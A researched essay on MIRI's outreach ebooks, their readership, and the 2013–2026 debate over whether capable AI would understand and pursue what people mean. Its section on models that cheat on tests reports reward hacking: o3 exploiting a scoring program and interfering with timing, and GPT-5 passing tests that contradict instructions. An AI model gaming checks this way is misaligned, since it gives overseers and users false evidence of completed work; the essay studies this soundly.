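If MIRI received the full $2.99 for each copy, $7,000 in income would represent about 2,300 sales. If every sale went through a shop that kept 30%, MIRI would have received $2.09 a copy, and the same income would represent about 3,300 sales. There may have been fewer sales, because buyers on MIRI's site could pay more than the suggested price. For example, if 70 buyers had paid $50 each, they would have provided half the income, and fewer than 1,200 people paying $2.99 would have provided the rest.

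These calculations exclude anyone who paid nothing, because free downloads did not affect the $7,000 MIRI made. Readers who paid nothing were not necessarily new to MIRI or uninterested in supporting it. When Yudkowsky's book came out, one supporter chose to pay nothing because he would rather donate directly than lose part of the money to transaction fees. Another reader said he would pay nothing for the moment because he had only a debit card that the checkout did not accept, and would look into donating another way.

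There isn't even an income figure for the 2015 book, *Rationality*. MIRI (2016) lists its release among the organisation's general activities in a review of that year's work, but gives no download count. By then MIRI had "deemphasized" outreach, and it devoted most of the review to its mathematical research.

A download count would also have been a flawed measure of readership. MIRI found a fault in the Kindle version soon after release and asked everyone who had bought it to download it again, so a simple counter would have recorded some readers twice. One person tried fifteen times to download the book, but only one attempt started, and it stopped after 1.5 of 30.6 megabytes. Other people had already read the essays in an unofficial ebook of everything Yudkowsky had posted from 2006 to 2010. One of them remembered reading it on hundreds of long school bus journeys. New readers could also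 use Yudkowsky's free web edition or the audiobook, neither of which would appear in MIRI's download figures.

For comparison, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* reached the *New York Times* list of science bestsellers in August 2014. In its review of that year, MIRI called the book the best available summary of the problem but gave no sales figure. MIRI wrote that public discussion of its concerns had "massively increased" in 2014, mostly because of other people's work, and credited much of this to Bostrom's book and to warnings by Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. MIRI hosted Bostrom in Berkeley on his book tour and ran an online reading group for *Superintelligence*.

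### Who was likely to hear about the books

MIRI announced the ebooks mainly to people who already followed it, through its blog, its newsletter and LessWrong. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Rationality From AI to Zombies was released today*, also announced the 2015 book. It quoted the beginning of Yudkowsky's preface and told readers where to download the book, but did not explain who Yudkowsky was, which most people on that forum would already have known.

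The known reviews of *Smarter Than Us* reached only a slightly wider audience. Goertzel, the AI researcher whose criticism Armstrong answered, reviewed it in *H+ Magazine*. He praised the book for avoiding the jargon of most MIRI writing but found its faith in moral philosophy highly unrealistic. *H+ Magazine* was a transhumanist publication, so its readers were more like the people MIRI had attracted in its first years than the general public. Blinkist's *Smarter Than Us Book Summary* is a slightly better sign of wider interest, because Blinkist sells summaries of popular non-fiction to a large audience. The company advertises 44 million members, but it offers thousands of titles, and few members may have opened this one.

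Ratings on bookselling sites are also scarce. Apple shows six for *Smarter Than Us*, and MIRI's current sale page for it shows two. On Goodreads, *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* has 183 ratings, averaging about 3.8 out of five stars, and 18 written reviews. Most people who read a book never rate it, so these counts give only a minimum number of readers and cannot be used to estimate the total.

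The reviews suggest that some readers already knew the subject and read the ebook to see whether it would suit someone else. One of the earliest reviews, from three days after the release, uses the term "seed AI", meaning a simple AI that improves itself, which a beginner would not know. Another early reviewer recommends the book to people who haven't seen anything from LessWrong, which suggests that he had. Two others describe it as useful for persuading or informing laypeople.

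Some outsiders read the book. A reviewer in 2017 described himself as a layman and found it easy to follow. Another, in 2016, had already started on popular books about the future of technology and wished he had read this one first. Muehlhauser's argument about human values convinced him, and after reading it he ranked the control of powerful AI as the second most important problem of the century, after climate change. A software worker who reviewed the book in 2014 thought all its points were well known and its style suited to twelve-year-olds. His review suggests that the book could be too easy for people in the industry, although many of the forum's members thought the subject too hard to explain to their families.

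Yudkowsky's book drew the opposite complaint. One LessWrong member, who had read most of the essays years before, thought of buying the new ebook for other people but quickly concluded that the gift would fail and might make it harder to interest them later. A relative of his was starting high school and liked science, but her family was very religious. Because the book repeatedly uses religion as an example of bad thinking, he expected them to take it away and keep him away from her. He also found unexplained terms such as "probability distribution" and references that only people who knew the old blogs would understand, and said that the editors were "preaching to the choir".

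Bensinger agreed with much of this. He promised a glossary and fewer technical asides, and considered revising the first two parts so that religious readers could start with the second. But he thought removing the criticism of religion would mean writing a different book, and accepted that this one would work less well for believers.

The examples suited the readers Yudkowsky already had. In the annual survey of LessWrong users, *2014 Survey Results*, 80% of the 1,503 respondents called themselves atheists and 4% called themselves committed believers. Most of the people around them would have been much more religious, so a loyal reader had fewer people to give the book to than one might expect for a free book. When one member said he was sending it to all his friends, another replied that sending it was the easy part, and that he had not worked out how to make them read it.

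### How people came to LessWrong

The LessWrong surveys included questions about how people had found the site and how much of the Sequences they had read, but none that named the three ebooks. *2012 Survey Results* reports responses from before MIRI published any of the ebooks, and the 2014 survey came out after the two short ones but before *Rationality*. A 2016 survey, a year after *Rationality*, had 3,083 respondents. Its organiser had also invited people who had moved from LessWrong to other blogs and forums.

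| Share of respondents | 2012 | 2014 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found LessWrong through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel | 22.1% | 25.6% | 26.4% |
| Had read all or almost all of the Sequences | 24.9% | 28.4% | 23.3% |
| Had never heard of the Sequences | 8.4% | 7.1% | 10.3% |

Between 2014 and 2016, the share of survey respondents who had read nearly all the Sequences fell by five percentage points, even though MIRI had released them as an ordered, free ebook in the meantime. The ebook may still have helped, since the 2016 survey included many more people who mostly used other sites and so had less reason to read LessWrong's founding essays. Surveying the same people before and after the ebook appeared could have separated its effect from that of the change in respondents. More than three quarters of respondents in 2016 had not read the whole collection, so the ebook did not make doing so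 normal.

Muehlhauser's old blog, Common Sense Atheism, was one of the smaller routes to LessWrong. It had brought in 20 of the respondents to the 2012 survey, 21 in 2014 and 19 in 2016. Some of them may have been the same people each time.

MIRI also announced the 2015 book to effective altruists. *EA Survey 2017 Series How Do People Get Into EA* asked members of that community how they had first heard of effective altruism. The two most common answers were personal contact and LessWrong, with "Other book, article, or blog post" a distant third. That category doesn't separate MIRI's ebooks from other writing, so their share of it is unknown. The survey also asked about effective altruism, not AI, and a person can become interested in one without the other.

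Both communities' surveys may also have reached too many people from some groups and too few from others. *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists Results and Analysis* warns of this problem. Nobody had a list of all effective altruists from which to draw a random sample, so the organisers looked where they expected to find them. The hardest people to find are those who read a free ebook alone and never joined a forum, and they could be most of the readers of a book addressed to the general public.

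### The Harry Potter novel and the helpers

MIRI judged that telling strangers about AI risk rarely worked. During 2013 its staff went to networking events and tried several ways of explaining superintelligence. MIRI thought these conversations had negligible value because people new to effective altruism, rationality and similar ideas needed too much background to follow the argument. Posts on social media seemed worthwhile only for keeping existing supporters interested. Muehlhauser thought the two ebooks of 2013 had probably been worth the small expense, but said he had no specific evidence because they were so recent.

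He was much more enthusiastic about *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. When he asked new helpers how they had found MIRI, they named the novel most often, ahead of the Sequences. A year later, in its review of 2014, MIRI called the novel a "surprisingly effective" tool for drawing attention to its work.

The novel had a large audience. For *HP*, a page of statistics about the novel, the essayist Gwern collected 33,332 reviews posted on FanFiction.net by 2017. That is far more than the 18 Goodreads reviews of Muehlhauser's book, though the novel had fewer reviewers than reviews because readers could review each chapter separately. In the 2014 LessWrong survey, 60% of respondents had read all the chapters published by then.

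In 2013 MIRI also gave schools, universities and companies more than 2,500 paperbacks of the novel's first seventeen chapters. The paperback stopped partway through the seventeenth, so anyone who wanted to continue had to find that chapter online. According to the website's statistics, people visited that chapter much more often than the others, apart from the first ten and the newest. Muehlhauser's best guess was that the paperback brought 100 to 400 people a month to the website.

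This is better evidence than MIRI had for any of the ebooks, because it links printed copies to something readers did later. But reading chapter 17 does not mean that someone became interested in AI, and Muehlhauser had to guess how many visitors would have gone there anyway. MIRI was willing to give away thousands of paperbacks of a novel that hardly mentioned its mission, then hesitated to spend two hours on a paperback of *Smarter Than Us*, which explained it. This was a reasonable choice if indirect outreach worked as much better as Muehlhauser believed.

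His questions to new helpers could not show that it did, because they left out the novel's readers who never helped. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people read the novel and 50 of them later help MIRI, while 2,000 read an ebook and 4 of them help. Asking all 54 helpers would make the novel look far more successful. Yet one in 500 ebook readers helped, compared with one in 2,000 novel readers, so an ebook reader was four times as likely to help. This is selection bias, in which the choice of whom to ask affects the answer.

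Helpers were a small group even within MIRI's own community. Of the 1,011 people who answered the 2014 LessWrong survey's question about donations to MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality, at least three quarters had given nothing. The survey covered a much wider group than Muehlhauser had asked, and about a quarter of its respondents had also found the community through the novel, which supports his impression that it was an important way in. The survey leaves out everyone who finished the story and went on to read something else.

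The two books also differed in cost. Yudkowsky treated the novel as a private project, but MIRI kept paying his salary while he took time off from his other work to write it, whereas the ebook of Muehlhauser's old chapters cost little. Even if the novel brought in the most helpers overall, finding one more that way could still be expensive, so an organisation deciding what to do next would need to know how many more helpers another month of his writing would bring and what else he could do in that month.

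The ebooks also had much less time to bring in helpers. When Muehlhauser published his assessment, *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* was less than a year old, while the novel and the Sequences had been online for years. Someone who discovers a subject as a student may need several years before they can do research on it or afford a large donation.

Asking for a person's first contact also misses whatever convinced them later. One listener wrote in comments on Yudkowsky's book that a new boyfriend had encouraged her to read LessWrong, so she would have named him if Muehlhauser had asked how she first came across MIRI. She got through *Rationality* because she liked audiobooks, and by the end she had decided to stop telling herself she couldn't do anything and look for a way to help, either by earning money to give away or by joining a project. Years later, she reported that her interest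 in AI safety had drawn her to a workshop run jointly with MIRI, and that she now worked in the field, mostly as an organiser.

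## Would a smarter machine not know what we meant? The dispute from 2013 to 2026

Armstrong's imaginary machine cures cancer by killing everyone who might get it. To do that, it would have to know a great deal about people, presumably including that they wanted to live. A machine that didn't know this would probably be too stupid to be much of a threat, and if it did know, its programmers could simply tell it to do what they meant. Either way the danger seems to disappear. Many readers of MIRI's work have raised some version of this objection.

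Bill Hibbard made an early version of this objection in a 2006 argument with Yudkowsky about AI. Yudkowsky imagined programmers who train a neural network to recognise smiling faces and then make smiles the goal of a superintelligence, which fills the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that this machine was intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human one. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, quoted the exchange, sided with Hibbard and turned his complaint into a general argument.

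### The machine that knows it can be wrong

Richard Loosemore, of Wells College in New York State, had already made his case on IEET's website. His targets included a MIRI FAQ in which Muehlhauser wrote that a superintelligence programmed to maximise human happiness might rewire people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore wrote that most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this, yet Muehlhauser called the machine superintelligent.

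His argument has four steps:

1. An intelligent machine knows that its reasoning can go wrong. Its concepts are vague, its probabilities may be mistaken, and it has to cut long searches short.
2. When its programmers protest that they never meant anything like the jars, they give it evidence that its reasoning has gone wrong this time.
3. In MIRI's stories the machine carries on regardless, as if its conclusions could not be mistaken.
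4. No coherent mind could accept the first step and behave as in the third, so a machine like this is extremely implausible.

Loosemore called the assumption behind the third step the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He found it in Muehlhauser and Helm's Golem Genie, which follows its instructions literally, and blamed it on designs in which an AI reasons with explicit statements and picks the plan with the highest expected score. He preferred a design in which many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible, so that no single instruction could override everything else the machine knew about happiness. He observed that nobody had built a general intelligence of the first kind, while the roughly seven billion people alive were all examples of the second.

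He even predicted that a machine of the first kind would notice the contradiction and "spontaneously self-modify to make itself safe". In the version he posted on LessWrong, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he said only that it would make itself less unstable and "(probably) safer".

The second step is the weak one. The programmers' protest shows that the machine has made a mistake only if its goal was to do what they wanted. An accountant may know that parliament never intended a tax loophole. She may also check her work twice because she knows she sometimes misreads the law. But if her aim is to reduce her client's bill, neither fact gives her a reason to leave the loophole alone.

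Loosemore replied that in the stories he was criticising, the machine sincerely tries to make people happy. He argued that if its goal includes checking its plans against what the programmers meant, it has as much reason to check as to do anything else. Yudkowsky had considered such a check and called it an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why a machine that had to consult the programmers before acting would rewire their brains without asking them first.

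Loosemore was right about that rule. "Ask before you act" and "make the programmers as satisfied as possible" are different instructions, and the brain surgery follows only from the second. But a machine given the first could still ask its question in a misleading way, or treat a large step as too minor to mention. Someone also has to get the rule into the machine, which Loosemore takes for granted.

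Bundy (2016), in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, gave a different reason for reassurance. He thought that any threat came from machines that were "too dumb", which could harm individuals but not humanity as a whole. This holds as long as a machine that is bad at understanding people is also bad at everything else. But a system could be poor at guessing intentions and excellent at designing viruses, although it might then struggle to get anyone to make them.

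### The genie that understands the wish

Bensinger answered Loosemore in September 2013 in "The genie knows, but doesn't care". He accepted that a superintelligence would understand a wish, probably better than the person who wished it. But a machine can understand what people value and still act on some other goal, much as biologists understand natural selection and still use contraception.

Bensinger argued that programmers couldn't solve this problem just by giving the machine the goal of doing what they mean, because they would have to write the goal before the machine understood much. He expected them to start with a simple AI that would improve itself. Suppose they write its goal on day 1 and it learns to understand English on day 500. On day 1 the words "do what we mean" are just a string of letters to it, so the programmers have to replace them with criteria they can express in code.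 By day 500 the machine can see that the criteria don't match what the programmers meant, but it judges everything by those criteria, including any proposal to change them.

One step of the argument fails if the machine understands English on day 300 and the programmers settle its goal on day 400, because they can then use its understanding to describe the goal. In 2013, Bensinger did not expect this order. He thought that programming a machine to understand "Be Friendly!" might be at least as difficult as programming it to be friendly, because "meaning" might turn out to be thousands of separate problems. He thought machines would eventually understand people, but too late to help programmers set their goals.

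Engineers later built language models in roughly the opposite order. They first trained a network to predict huge amounts of human writing, then trained it to act as a helpful assistant. By the second stage, it could already interpret ordinary requests. This removes Bensinger's reason for thinking that programmers would have to do without the machine's knowledge, though it does not refute his distinction between knowing and caring.

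### Goertzel's doubts about philosophy

Goertzel instead doubted that philosophers could supply the goal. He published his review of *Smarter Than Us*, "Saving the World with Analytical Philosophy", on 28 February 2014, eleven days after MIRI announced the book. A long excerpt survives in the comments on *GO FAI a Kite!* (2014), a blog post that calls two rival schools of AI research con artists. The reader who pasted it there introduced it as "More propaganda from the usual suspects", so at least one outsider saw Goertzel and MIRI as being on the same side.

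Goertzel liked the book's clear writing but objected to the idea that moral philosophers would save the world by clarifying human values until programmers could build them into a machine. "I really doubt it!" he wrote. Armstrong replied with four points and the more modest hope of dividing up the problem and solving some of its parts. His reply makes philosophy sound much more useful than Goertzel had allowed, but none of the four points explains how to build a value into a machine. Goertzel added a response to the end of his review, and Armstrong replied wearily that he had already addressed the point several times.

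Goertzel's (2015) journal essay *Superintelligence*, about Bostrom's book of the same name, also discussed Yudkowsky's *Rationality*. Goertzel found nearly all of Bostrom's core ideas in Yudkowsky's writing, often in a plainer and more extreme form. He thought Bostrom wrote for sober adults, while Yudkowsky wrote for young enthusiasts who wanted to belong to a club of very bright people.

He praised the chapter on the fragility of value, and concluded from it that a short phrase such as "make us happy" has its usual meaning only among people who share a human culture. He thought this counted against building AI by having programmers give it an explicit formula to maximise. An AI that spent time with people might absorb their values without anyone writing them down, much as a child does, though he admitted that it might also learn the wrong lessons.

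Goertzel also accused MIRI of treating what could happen as what probably would. The laws of thermodynamics allow someone's head to reassemble itself into a robotic three-headed chicken that admires Chairman Mao, he wrote, but nobody worries about it. People around MIRI liked to say that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about humans. Goertzel agreed, but pointed out that engineers build and teach minds rather than picking them at random.

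This is a good reply to an argument that merely counts possible minds, but a weaker one to concerns about mistakes that engineers are likely to make. If they reward a machine whenever its work looks good to them, they may get one that is skilled at making work look good, and that result would have little to do with chance. Goertzel also shared MIRI's view that an AI free to rewrite itself would probably abandon its original goals, which makes even a good upbringing harder to rely on. But he rejected the final step, from changed goals to human extinction.

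### What GPT-4 changed

In 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model that could give sensible answers to ethical questions and usually did what a user meant by a request. Some people concluded that MIRI had been wrong to think machines would lack common sense. MIRI's defenders answered that the problem had always been to make a machine care. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, thought that both sides had skipped something. He distinguished three tasks:

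- *Understanding.* The machine has an accurate idea of what people value, although it may lie about it or keep silent.
- *Specification.* People have a function they can actually use, one that rates any outcome about as well as an ordinary person would.
- *Motivation.* The machine tries to bring about the outcomes that the function rates highly.

Barnett agreed that MIRI had never thought understanding would be the obstacle, and asked readers not to interpret him as saying it had. He claimed instead that MIRI had expected both specification and motivation to be hard, and that GPT-4 had made specification look much easier. A person could describe two possible endings to the fire in Yudkowsky's essay, ask the model which was worse and read its reasons. Near-future models could judge pictures and other kinds of information too, and programmers could use their answers as a rough substitute for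 the list of values nobody had managed to write.

Barnett supported his reading of MIRI with its own publications. Nate Soares, a senior figure at the organisation, wrote in 2016 that extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares discussed the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's instruction left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett did not expect AI systems of the near future to fail dramatically at such a task, and offered to bet on whether they would soon judge outcomes about as reliably as people do.

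A defender could argue that a superintelligence would need a much better guide to morality than an average person can give. Barnett thought this standard was unreasonable and was not the one Yudkowsky had used. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, the wish leaves out judgments that the user would make himself. By that standard, a machine that judges as well as an ordinary person has what the wish lacked.

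### Yudkowsky and Bensinger reply

Yudkowsky replied that he had "never since 1996" thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict something as simple as what people would approve of. He thought accurate prediction was straightforward in theory, but shaping a machine's preferences was hard. He wrote that the complexity of human wishes mattered because it determined how much people would have to get into those preferences. Barnett answered that he had never accused Yudkowsky of thinking the prediction would be hard. The objection was fair, since Yudkowsky had opened by discussing whether a machine would understand what people want, while Barnett's claim was about specifying it.

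Another participant restated the disagreement as one about how long a message is needed to describe human values. In this summary, Yudkowsky thinks the message is long, so a machine is very unlikely to end up with those values by luck. Barnett thinks the message can now be short, because a programmer can tell the machine to ask GPT what is good. Barnett called the summary reasonably accurate.

Kolmogorov complexity, the measure Yudkowsky used in his essay, makes the point more exact. Let V be all of someone's value judgments and M a model of the world. K(V) is the length of the shortest program that reproduces V, and K(V | M) is the length of the shortest program that does so on a machine that already contains M. K(V) can be very large even when K(V | M) is small. Suppose, similarly, that a novel is 500,000 characters long. A reader in a library that owns it could request it with a 20-character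 shelf mark.

Barnett's point weakens Yudkowsky's claim that no safe wish is smaller than an entire human morality, at least for a machine that already has a good model of people. But it does not show that the machine will use the short description its makers had in mind. A language model also contains many ideas close to what people value, such as what they claim to value, or what would earn a high rating from a tired reviewer. Each of these has a short description too, so a small error may pick out the wrong one, and engineers who train a model on human ratings may not be able to tell which one it has learned.

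A critic of Barnett objected that it also takes very few words to tell a machine to ring a random phone number and ask what is good, and nobody thinks that makes a superintelligence safe. Others found the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slow and knows little about the decision, whereas a language model can be part of the system making the decision, with access to the same information and reasoning. They were right about this practical difference, but the objection still applies if the rest of the system has no reason to follow the model's advice.

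Bensinger similarly argued that if someone had told Yudkowsky in 2008 that machines would master language years before they became superintelligent, Yudkowsky would not have said that a major part of the problem was solved. Bensinger asked for concrete ways that good language skills would help. One reply was to make an AI think aloud in ordinary text, so that people could read its reasoning before it acted. Bensinger noted that MIRI had already shown interest in this through its Visible Thoughts Project, but he doubted that it solved a major part of the problem, even combined with a few similar ideas.

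His account of what Yudkowsky would have said is impossible to check. A critic in the same discussion gave a different history, in which MIRI had assumed that machines would grasp human concepts only just before becoming superintelligent, or afterwards. A remark that Barnett quoted supports part of this history. In it, one of Yudkowsky's allies admitted that the two of them had not expected AI to reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. Their surprise at the timing doesn't show that MIRI had thought the skill would solve its problem, though Bensinger's 2013 essay had given the difficulty of the skill as one reason the problem was hard.

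### Does GPT-4 care?

Neither side could determine GPT-4's motives by inspecting it. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett granted that the model might only be predicting moral answers, or lying about its motives. He thought it more plausible that its training had worked, and that good behaviour generalises to new situations as other learned abilities do. He added that this did not immediately settle what would happen with machines smarter than people.

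Some participants in the 2023 discussion went further and asked what evidence could show that a system was "only predicting" human preferences. One researcher who shared much of MIRI's view conceded that current models care about people's preferences, in some sense. He asked whether they would still care once engineers made them more powerful and let them work unsupervised for long periods. He said he would be more optimistic if developers could, without relying on separate filters, make models that users could not trick into ignoring their rules.

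This is more useful than arguing about whether a model "really" cares, because people can test it. It also changes what the ebooks' argument has to show. Muehlhauser and Armstrong write as if a machine either has the right values or doesn't, but a language model may behave well in most conversations and badly in a few unusual ones.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* questions whether a machine has to share human values. Its author would rather build systems that follow instructions safely than systems that pursue their own long-term plans for the world. Such a system mainly needs a dependable tendency to reject "rogue behavior". It could have a poor grasp of music or friendship and still refuse to deceive its operators. If this is right, engineers have more room for error than the fragility argument allows, because that argument is about a machine that shapes the whole future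 by its own values. They still have to make the refusals reliable, including in situations training didn't cover.

### What the ebooks had claimed

The people arguing in 2023 mostly quoted MIRI's essays and talks. The ebooks are a better guide to what MIRI told the public, and they do not all support the same reading.

| Book | On whether the machine understands people | On whether people can state the goal |
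|---|---|---|
| *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* | A mind with a different origin would lack our common sense | No simple principle will work |
| *Smarter Than Us* | An AI could talk its listeners into almost anything | Programmers must define every ambiguous term |
| *Rationality* | The Outcome Pump understands nothing, but it isn't an AI | No safe wish is smaller than an entire human morality |

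Muehlhauser comes closest to the view that Yudkowsky disowned. In his example, a mind from elsewhere has to be told not to put squid in a cake, which is a failure of understanding. A reader with no other source could reasonably conclude that MIRI expected powerful machines to be baffled by everyday requests. The example now looks dated, because language models can write a cake recipe without being warned about squid. But Muehlhauser also allowed that an AI might learn a person's values from a map of their brain, so he did not think that machines must always remain ignorant.

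Armstrong's book is harder to read that way. The program on his laptop could hardly manipulate a guard without understanding the guard's hopes and fears. So when the book warns about misunderstood instructions, the problem must be that the programmers don't know how to write down what they want. MIRI's announcement made this explicit, warning that AIs "will do what we say", which is "not necessarily what we mean". It said that programmers would have to explain the entire system of human values to an alien mind, clarifying every edge case.

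This is the specification problem as Barnett describes it, and the announcement presents it as the main difficulty. A programmer in 2026 who wants a model to respect patients' consent can write a sentence or two, without first defining "patient" or "consent", and correct the model when it goes wrong. So Barnett is right about Armstrong's book. Its central chapters are about writing instructions, and part of that work has turned out to be much easier than Armstrong expected.

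Yudkowsky's best evidence is in *Rationality*. The wish essay concerns how long a complete description of human judgment would be, and that length does not prevent a machine from learning it. His essay on ghosts in the machine warns that no sensible person inside the computer will correct a bad instruction, and this applies even if the machine understands the instruction perfectly. But very few general readers would have reached those essays, and the two short ebooks gave them a simpler story about machines that take people literally.

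### Models that cheat on tests

Researchers can test the distinction between understanding and motivation on current AI systems. They call behaviour specification gaming when it meets the letter of a stated goal in a way the goal's author did not want. It is easiest to study in programming, where a computer can score the result and people can check how the model got it.

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, described many cases of models raising their scores by exploiting the test instead of doing the work. OpenAI's o3 did this in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30%) at a set of AI research tasks called RE-Bench, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at a larger set of mostly software tasks. The RE-Bench tasks let the model see how its score was calculated, which may explain much of the difference. In one of them, o3 was supposed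 to make a piece of code run faster. Instead, it found the correct answer that the scoring program had already worked out, returned that, and interfered with the way the program measured time.

METR also asked o3 whether behaviour of this kind fitted the user's intentions, and it answered no ten times out of ten. This fits Bensinger's slogan and is awkward for Loosemore, because o3 can recognise the mismatch between a score and an intention, yet still pursues the score. But a model that condemns cheating when asked about it may not have been considering the user's intentions when it cheated.

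The finding also counts against MIRI's phrase that AIs will do what we say. The user told o3 to speed up the code, but o3 satisfied the scoring program without doing so, which was neither what the user said nor what the user meant. The ebooks' advice to worry about wording therefore misses part of the problem, since better wording will not help much if the model is responding to the score. MIRI's later books for the public pay more attention to how training shapes what a machine pursues.

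A second study removed most of the doubt about what counts as cheating. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the automatic tests for existing programming problems to contradict the written instructions. In one version they changed an expected answer by one, so the test for a function that adds two numbers might accept only 5 as the sum of 2 and 2. Any program that passed must therefore have broken the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tests in one set of realistic software problems.

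That is a high rate, but the experiment puts the model in an odd position. Programmers normally expect their code to pass the tests, so a model might take the test as a better guide to what the user wants. The researchers found that how often the model cheated depended heavily on the wording of the request and the model's access to the tests. Instructions can therefore still influence this behaviour, which is more encouraging than Armstrong's examples, where each repair opens another loophole. But a developer would still have to find the right wording before leaving a model to work alone.

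Neither study is much evidence about fragility of value, because the models broke the rules of a programming exercise and nobody lost anything they could not recover. The results do support the ebooks' more modest claim that a capable system can score well on a measure while failing at the task it was meant to measure. They also weaken the hope that this problem will disappear once a system is clever enough to know what people intended.

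Cheating also makes it harder to tell how capable a system is. METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person two hours. In June 2026 METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored the cheating, but did not consider the figures robust.

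The higher estimate is at least 24 times the lower one. The estimate rises if the evaluators count runs that end in cheating as successes, and falls if they count them as failures. Both choices are reasonable, because a model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, but it may have been able to do it honestly and cheated because that was easier. An employer deciding whether to trust the model with a week's work would want the stricter count. Someone worried about what the model could do if it ignored its instructions might learn more from the generous one.

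This result bears on the ebooks' argument about power as well as the one about instructions. Armstrong assumed that people would struggle to control a machine much more capable than themselves, and they would want to know beforehand how close they were to building one. Because the range was so wide, GPT-5.6 Sol's testers could not tell from the score alone how close the model was to that point. The range does not show that it was anywhere near. The testers could still examine the runs, identify the cheating and calculate the result more than one way, an opportunity that nobody in the ebooks' stories gets once the machine is in charge.

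## MIRI's return to general readers, 2024–2026

In early 2024, MIRI made public communication a priority again, eleven years after cutting it back. Malo Bourgon, who had recently become chief executive, announced in a strategy update that policy and communication would probably rank above research. MIRI now wanted the major governments to agree to stop developing AI smarter than people until humanity understood it far better, and communication was mainly a way to get that agreement.

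### Why MIRI changed its mind

In 2017 MIRI began a large new research programme that relied more on engineering than its earlier mathematical work had, but in December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that this effort had "largely failed". Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that on 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced a new MIRI strategy called "death with dignity", ostensibly as a joke. Bourgon wrote in earnest that researchers were very unlikely to make AI safe in time. MIRI had polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, and their median estimate was that general AI was nine years away.

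Meanwhile, the public had become easier to talk to about AI risk. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, and his article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. MIRI had not expected so many people without a technical background to respond sensibly. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected researchers in the field, also gave public warnings. Bourgon attended a US Senate forum where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking everyone for their probability of doom.

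In 2013 MIRI thought that Oxford and Cambridge could do outreach with more prestige, and that newcomers needed too much background to follow the argument. By 2023 newcomers had learned much of that background without MIRI's help, for example by using ChatGPT and seeing that a machine could hold a conversation.

MIRI also needed to reach different people. A mathematical problem might need a few dozen talented researchers, whom MIRI could find through a forum or a Harry Potter story. An international treaty needs support from politicians, who need support from voters, most of whom will never work on AI. So MIRI could have been right to return to direct outreach even if Muehlhauser was right that it had produced few useful helpers.

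Bourgon wrote that policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to. A colleague disagreed in a footnote, arguing that MIRI was still better at research. The colleague expected more from technical arguments aimed at government scientists and AI companies than from philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

### A thirty-dollar hardback

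Yudkowsky and Soares, by then MIRI's president, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Little, Brown published on 16 September 2025. In a newsletter, MIRI called the book its "major attempt to warn the policy world and the general public about AI". Book Outlet gives the hardback's list price as $30, ten times what MIRI had suggested readers pay for Muehlhauser's ebook.

The title was deliberately blunt. According to the *Book Review* on the blog Astral Codex Ten, MIRI believed the public was tired of carefully tested messages and might respond to an unambiguous one. Yudkowsky accepted that it might put some people off. "Someone, at some point, just has to say what's actually happening," he told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*. Yudkowsky and Soares put their conclusions on the cover, whereas Muehlhauser, who also stated his without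 much hedging, spent seven chapters preparing readers for them.

MIRI continued to offer free writing, including a planned online supplement to the book. In the post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a contributor writing as yams (2025) expected the supplement to run to between 150,000 and 300,000 words, which would make it longer than the 256-page book that readers had to buy. The website also carried a draft treaty. Foreign publishers arranged translations of the book, but MIRI asked for volunteers to translate the supplement, much as Brazilian readers had once begun translating *Rationality*. In its *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* post, MIRI offered discussion questions to reading groups and said it might supply copies.

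The campaign was much larger than anything MIRI had done for the ebooks. In 2014 Muehlhauser had doubted that a paperback of *Smarter Than Us* was worth two hours of staff time. By late 2025 MIRI had about seven people working full time on communication, including both authors, and the book had been their main recent project. It cost far more to produce and promote than it earned.

### How many people it reached

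The LessWrong post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list* reports that the book ranked seventh on the *New York Times* list for combined print and electronic non-fiction, and eighth among hardbacks. One commenter asked what this meant, since the book had few Amazon reviews. Another replied that bookshops consider the list when deciding what to stock. The list shows how a book sold compared with others that week, but not how many copies it sold. No sales total seems to be public, so nobody outside the publisher can say how many more readers the book had than the ebooks.

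MIRI (2025) called the launch a success in its December newsletter. In its fundraising appeal that month, MIRI (2025) described "a pretty significant splash" and mentioned that the book was on *The New Yorker*'s list of the year's best so far. MIRI also wrote that millions of people had watched interviews with the authors, and that several members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking. It said it was too early to be confident about the book's effect.

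This assessment comes from an organisation asking for money, and a politician's praise for a book is weak evidence that he will vote differently. MIRI was also still looking for someone to measure which of its messages worked. In 2013 Muehlhauser had at least asked new helpers how they found MIRI, but in 2025 the published evidence was mostly about attention.

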